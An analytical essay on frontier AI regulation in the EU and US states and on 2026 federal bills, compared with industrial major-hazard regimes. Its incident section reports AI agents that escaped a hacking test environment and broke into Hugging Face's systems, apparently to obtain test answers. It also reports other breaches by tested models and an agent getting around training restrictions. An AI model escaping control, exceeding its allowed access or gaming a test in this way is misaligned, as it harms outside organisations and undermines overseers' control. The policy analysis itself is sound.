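The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It set rules for uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices, but no specific duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still amending the text. Rules for specific uses did not fit a model that people could use for almost anything. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for regulating model developers only through codes of conduct, but the final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gave developers binding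 duties.

A successful product therefore prompted these rules, and the legislators had a suitable bill in front of them, as British MPs did in 1974.

The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Like the tonnage limits for chemical stores, this threshold is crude but easy to check in advance. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

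A code of practice published in July 2025 details how companies can comply with the Act. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, or show this some other way. A signatory must write a report on each new model for the Commission's AI Office, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

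The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models before release, so the Act is closer to Britain's rules for chemical sites than to those for offshore platforms.

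### The veto of SB 1047

California tried to go further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down completely, and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued to stop them.

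OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, which could give the public a false sense of security.

The veto still shows how much easier it is to reject a strict law when nobody has died. After Piper Alpha, British ministers immediately accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations. Newsom could veto a bill that had passed both houses, promise something better and face no bereaved families. He might have vetoed it even after an accident, since his objection to the size threshold would have been just as valid.

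Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement for the vetoed bill, and the law he signed exactly a year after the veto adopted key elements of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. The new law dropped the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits.

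### What SB 53 requires

The new law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to a floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law.

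In the opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature justified the law by citing the experts' report and a concern that advanced systems could be capable of hacking, biological attacks or escaping control. It mentioned no accident. It also noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Much of SB 53 therefore made existing practice compulsory, which helps explain why it could pass without a disaster.

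It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it:

- decides when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- reduces that risk, and reviews the precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
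- uses outside assessors;
- protects the model from theft;
- responds to critical safety incidents.

It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. This second summary covers unreleased models, much as reactor regulators looked at experimental reactors as well as power stations.

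The framework binds the company that wrote it. If the company promises to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But SB 53 does not require the framework to achieve any particular level of safety. A company can weaken its promises as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

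Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

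SB 53 would not require a report if an AI agent broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage was not catastrophic, and the agent had not deceived its developer in a way the law covers. The industrial equivalent is a gas leak that doesn't ignite. Europe's code is broader and requires signatories to report the theft of model weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

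SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report serious concerns to the attorney general without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

### New York and Illinois adopt the template

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, according to the National Law Review. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would change it.

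In a memorandum, Hochul said the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed a replacement that closely follows California's law. The new version drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

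Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical, but New York's wording is slightly firmer because a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules and ask for more information, including after an incident. Developers pay for it, and this dedicated funding is an advantage because British and Australian regulators struggled for years to pay for enough specialists.

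From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest revenue that would bring it under the rule.

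Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored it, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the law was modelled on those in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, which had not had an AI catastrophe either, whereas states without a chemical disaster took their rules from places that had suffered one.

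Illinois added the audit requirement that California had dropped. In the other two states, companies describe their own commitments to third-party assessment, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The details here come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber passed. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can insist that this happens on its premises. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

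Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the Act's audit requirement a move from transparency to verification. That is accurate, but the auditor verifies compliance with the Act, which mainly means checking whether the company has a framework and follows it. Such an audit might have found that Esso had skipped the hazard study at Longford if Esso had promised to do it, but the auditor would not have told Esso that the study was necessary.

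### California's rules for auditors

There is no established profession to carry out yearly audits, and on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. These organisations must have technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and be independent of the companies they assess, and the agency will set out how to suspend or remove those that fall short. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and, from that date, bars anyone not on it from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

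Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this explicitly. It also provides that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The dates also align poorly, because Illinois's first compulsory audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before its registry has to exist.

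Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the laws a step in the right direction.

In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from his office, state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, linked the bill to that week's news of the threat from powerful AI systems and to Washington's failure to act. The news cannot explain the vote, because the state Senate had given the bill its final approval, 37 to 0, on 30 August, more than a week earlier. It may have made the signing more prominent.

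### What a safety case for an AI model would contain

Companies and researchers have discussed applying the safety case to AI since at least 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term much as platform regulators do and applies it to a single AI system in a given setting. It stresses that the reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

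Their illustration is a model that anyone with a free online account can use:

- The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, even if someone tries to make it do so. Experts identify the abilities that would be dangerous, and the developer shows that the model has none of them.
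- The evidence is the results of tests, the experts' reports and the findings of outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.
- The scope covers who can use the model, what safeguards are in place, and how much improvement the argument allows for. Once better prompting or further training uses up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

Nobody can observe a one-in-ten-million probability directly, so the number means little unless the argument behind it is sound. Buhl and colleagues offer this as a sketch and do not claim such a case would be good enough.

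The argument from inability also stops working as models improve. A developer whose model has dangerous abilities would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use those abilities. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more capable systems. They also acknowledged that critics in older industries say safety cases can create false confidence, and that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

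A developer's framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. The three state laws do not require this explanation. Companies must describe their thresholds and summarise their assessments, but they can report that a model passed every test without arguing that the tests were adequate.

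Only Europe's code comes close to requiring a safety case, because a signatory's model report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Act itself does not make such a report compulsory, since companies that have not signed the code can comply another way. But if the AI Office checks its reasoning, a signatory's report is effectively a safety case.

Checking companies' claims may be the harder part. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot establish trust, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

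Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want periodic reviews and additional ones after major releases and incidents. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, which could miss a change as dangerous as the temporary pipe at Flixborough.

### The laws against the parts of a major-hazard regime

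The table sets the four laws beside the main parts of the regimes for chemical sites and platforms.

| Part | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start of duties | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
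| Written safety argument | Only through the code | No; framework and summaries | No; framework and summaries | No; framework and summaries |
| Outside examination | AI Office can test models | At the company's choice | At the company's choice | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Power to refuse or stop a model | Cannot refuse in advance; can restrict, withdraw or recall | None | None; company must file basic details | None; company must file basic details |
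| Emergency plans for the public | None | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a major-hazard regime. It identifies the dangerous models, names a duty holder, and lets a regulator examine a model and remove it from the market. But it does not require emergency plans, and only companies that signed the code of practice have committed to providing a written argument that their models are safe. The Act is therefore weaker on paper than the European Community's first directive on major chemical hazards, which in 1982 required both from the largest sites.

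California's and New York's laws mainly require disclosure, along with incident reporting. New York's filing requirement resembles Britain's 1982 notification rules. Illinois also requires outside audits, but the auditor can only report, and the state cannot stop a model however bad the report is.

None of the four laws requires anyone to plan for an emergency outside the company. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the agencies that prepare for earthquakes and floods. Those agencies would be natural places to plan who should warn hospitals or network operators and how to cut off access to a model that is doing damage, but the laws don't require them to do so. A company's framework has to describe its own response to an incident, which corresponds to the on-site emergency plan in major-hazard regulation.

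The size of the penalties also matters. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million, but California could recover at most $1 million for one violation, which is roughly the company's revenue for 26 minutes. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry the company more than the state's penalty.

These laws have had little time to work. At the end of 2026, only the European and Californian duties applied, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for five months. California's emergency office must publish its first summary of incident reports from January 2027, New York's office from January 2028 and the Illinois agency by January 2029. The summaries must leave out the companies' names.

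## The AI incidents of 2026 and the bills that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt. AI companies disclosed more incidents of this kind over the next two months. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether near misses can lead to major-hazard regulation for AI, as the Flixborough and Piper Alpha disasters did for chemical plants and oil platforms. By early December, companies had paused some of their work, six chief executives had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and members of Congress had introduced many bills. Congress had passed none of the bills on the safety of the most powerful models.

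### What happened and what harm it did

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision, could attack computer systems, and had relaxed their usual restrictions for the test. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

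Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or data.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A week later the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, cited Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. In November the law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the leading companies had disclosed had caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

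The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic began during the companies' own tests, so a law that covered only what customers use would have missed them.

### The companies and the White House

Companies reacted within weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The company stopped that training run and then paused most work in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

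North Sea operators also fitted new shut-off valves before any inquiry told them to. But the AI companies chose what to pause and when to start again, and no regulator could enforce those decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, as did Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the calls two days later. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His question is fair, though biologists provided a partial answer in 1974 when they asked for a halt to some of their own experiments. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress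 could not rush AI legislation.

In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups argued that the summer's incidents called for binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The groups wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set those standards, and they wanted compulsory independent audits.

According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord, dated 29 September, relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and left open the possibility of later regulation.

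The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

The government had also stopped a model before the July breach. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department acted on a research finding,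 when nobody had died. But it was using a trade power, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once used its control of uranium to regulate a college reactor. Such a power can stop a model, but it does not require the developer to show that the model is safe.

### Bills that were ready before the breach

Several federal proposals already existed when the agents reached Hugging Face. In autumn 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before its release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft covering many aspects of AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 bills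 containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which a different committee has to consider.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit, much as Illinois will. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also need an "independent verification organisation" with continuous access to their records. This body would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which none of the three state laws requires an outsider to do.

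The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable" as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could justify leaving a large risk in place by predicting even larger benefits. British offshore platform operators, by contrast, have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even on a platform that earns a great deal.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is nearly the same as in the state laws: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The procedure has several steps:

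- The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. This order expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
- The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
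- Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

The commerce secretary would not have to wait for an accident or a near miss, as the regulator of private spaceflight must. But the government would bear the burden of proof, whereas a safety case puts it on the operator, who knows the plant. The secretary would have to show that a disaster was imminent using mostly the developer's own information. The verification body's duty to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours only partly makes up for this.

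The breach at Hugging Face probably would not have justified an order by itself, because the damage was far below the threshold. It probably would have been a reportable incident, since the summary, unlike California's law, lists loss of control as reportable even when no one is injured.

### A kill switch that might have missed the breach

Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They cited the breach as an example of what the bill was for. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew about the breach.

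The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a system or shut it down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

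The bill counts four kinds of event as incidents:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it behaves in a way its developer did not intend, killing at least ten people or doing at least $100 million of damage;
- it hides what it can do, or what it is doing, from the tools that monitor it;
- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

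Every category applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke a system into bad behaviour. OpenAI's breach began inside such a test. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report and that the department had no power to order anything, even though agents that leave a test and break into another company seem to fit the description of escaping control.

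The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might still accept OpenAI's argument. The department also could not easily settle the matter itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but not the definition of an incident.

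The exclusion is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour all the time, and a regulator that received a report on every instance would learn little. A better draft would keep the exclusion for events inside the test and drop it once a system reaches somebody else's computers.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still noted the gap on 26 November, four months after the bill was introduced. The drafters had guessed wrong about where a loss of control might start, as early regulators often do. The breach showed them the mistake before anyone was hurt, but they would have to revise the bill to correct it.

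### Other proposals

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until there was a federal agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems without permission, so if meeting one or two of the criteria were enough, the ban could cover models that companies have already built. The bill is the most anticipatory of the proposals, because the pause would not depend on an accident, and it is also the hardest to pass.

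In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a "duty of care" on AI developers. They would have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state laws. The main dispute was over who should run the safety tests.

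Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the secretary could also judge that proof inadequate and block the model, this would be close to a safety case. But the senators published no text. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. On 29 September, the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the senators might not be able to introduce one before the election. The accord may have eased the pressure on the senators, though the talks had stalled before Trump signed it.

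On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had its own draft. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. These thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking a model. The draft would also bar all other agencies from suspending a model and override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

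A company that writes its own rules has an interest in keeping them narrow. Getting a judge's approval also takes time, which matters if the risk is imminent.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model. They could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary reviews and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

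| Proposal | What the government could do | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Commerce secretary finds an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Nothing |
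| Senate duty-of-care draft | Request proof of precautions; block a release | Government judges the model unsafe; details unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to halt a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| American AI Security Act | Review models and make recommendations before release | Nothing; applies to every covered model |

### The election and the position in December

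On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, according to Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the poll combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and voters who are angry about their electricity bills may not care whether AI developers have to write safety cases.

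The new majorities are not large enough to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before Congress ended on 3 January. The bill was still in committee on 26 November. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act that month, but Trahan was rewriting it. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

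The AI measure that had gained the most ground by then was a tightening of chip export limits, which addressed a different problem. A scandal over Nvidia's ties to China had led members of both parties to push for it, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding it to the annual defence bill.

On 4 December AP reported no clear consensus in Congress on which safety proposals could become law. Members had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones. But more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus, partly to investigate incidents quickly and inform Congress about them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.

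Only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Britain took more than four years to make new regulations after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, so it is too early to say that the near misses won't lead to regulation. But British ministers had committed to new rules on the day the Piper Alpha inquiry reported, whereas the US president was still calling the danger from AI a hoax.

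### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI call an event like the July breach a "warning shot" if it reveals a greater danger while there is still time to act. They disagree about how much to expect from one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described the views of an AI company head he did not name. According to Russell in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the executive thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, because governments would then regulate. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that Russell described the executive's other scenario after the July breach. In that scenario, governments do nothing and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows.

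The remark is second-hand and anonymous, so nobody can ask the executive what would count as regulation. The lack of a federal law in December fits the prediction. The state laws fit it less well, and so do the June export controls, which took two models out of use without any disaster. Reactors are an awkward comparison, because the United States was licensing private ones thirty years before Chernobyl. A disaster could also make things worse if frightened legislators rushed through a poor law.

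Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that even a serious accident would change little unless people already understood what such an accident would mean. If an AI system caused deaths in many hospitals, for example, early reports might blame power cuts or faulty software, and the public might lose interest before investigators found the cause. They say a warning works only if people recognise it quickly, see that it confirms a danger they had heard about, and know what to do next.

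The July breach met most of these conditions. OpenAI confirmed the cause within days, experts had been warning about loss of control for years, and members of Congress had bills ready. That preparation probably explains why legislators could introduce two bills within 48 hours of the disclosure, but it did not produce a vote. Preparation seems necessary but not enough, as it was for the chemical regime that Robens proposed two years before Flixborough.

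Others think a useful warning may never come. They argue that to change policy, an event has to happen early enough, shock people, be clearly linked to AI and turn opinion against further development. Few plausible events would do all of this. Investigators might never prove that AI had helped someone start a pandemic. A military success would encourage governments to spend more on AI, and a cyberattack might lead them to buy AI for defence.

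The record of 2026 is mixed. A warning did come, and its link to AI was beyond dispute. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". But stolen credentials are not visibly shocking, and part of the response was about cyber defence. Gottheimer, for instance, wanted both the NSA reviews and more money for the agency that protects hospitals and power grids from hackers. The 2026 breaches also can't show whether a warning would come before a much more capable system did serious harm.

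David Krueger, one of the researchers who criticised the demand for strong evidence before regulation, thinks that governments could regulate AI without a disaster happening first. He argues that concern has grown steadily and rose very fast in 2026. Lost jobs and other effects of AI could create the political will to act, and smaller events like the July breach can draw attention to the danger. He also argues that politicians could safely wait for most kinds of disaster, because the victims would be other people. An AI catastrophe could kill politicians too, so those who understand this should treat it as seriously as the threat of war.

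The election supports part of his case. Voters put AI high on the agenda without a disaster, and data centres made it a local issue. His argument about self-interest has held up less well, because it can persuade only politicians who believe in the danger, and Trump has said he does not. Some Republicans evidently take the danger more seriously. Moran, Lawler and Hawley have backed bills that would let the government test or stop a model. The bills will expire with the old Congress in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

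## What the cases have in common, and which of their conditions hold for AI

By the end of 2026 the United States had warnings about catastrophic AI risk and several draft laws, but no federal regime. Britain was in much the same position over chemical plants in spring 1974, as was Victoria over gas plants in 1997. Both governments imposed strict duties only after an explosion. The regimes for American reactors and recombinant DNA were set up without one, and comparing them with the other cases may show what made that possible.

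### The four dates, case by case

Some of the dates below are judgment calls. The warning for British platforms is the Burgoyne committee's report, though one could argue for the inquiry into the 1965 Sea Gem collapse. For Norway it is the Petroleum Directorate's rejection of the first Statfjord B design, and for Australia it is the decision to write a national standard.

| Regime | First official warning | Workable design | Defining disaster | Duties bound operators | Verdict |
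|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British chemical sites | 1967 | 1972 (crude), 1976 (fuller) | Flixborough, 1974 | 1983 (notification), 1989 (existing sites' safety cases) | Reactive |
| European Community chemical sites | 1967, in Britain | 1976, in Britain | Seveso, 1976 | From 1984, in Britain | Reactive; borrowed by members with no accident |
| British offshore platforms | 1980 | 1984, onshore | Piper Alpha, 1988 | 1993; 1995 for existing platforms | Reactive |
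| Norwegian offshore platforms | 1976 | Partly by 1980 | Alexander L. Kielland, 1980 | 1977 (working conditions); after 1980 (safety evaluations) | Reactive |
| Victorian plants | 1991 | 1996 | Longford, 1998 | 2000 | Reactive |
| Western Australian plants | 1991 | 1996 | None at home | 1997 | Borrowed |
| American reactors | 1947 | 1951 | None | 1956 | Anticipatory |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976 | None | 1978 (British notification), 1991 (European directive) | Anticipatory |
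| Spaceflight passengers | 2004 | None | None; one death in 2014 | Not before 2028 | Waits for an accident |

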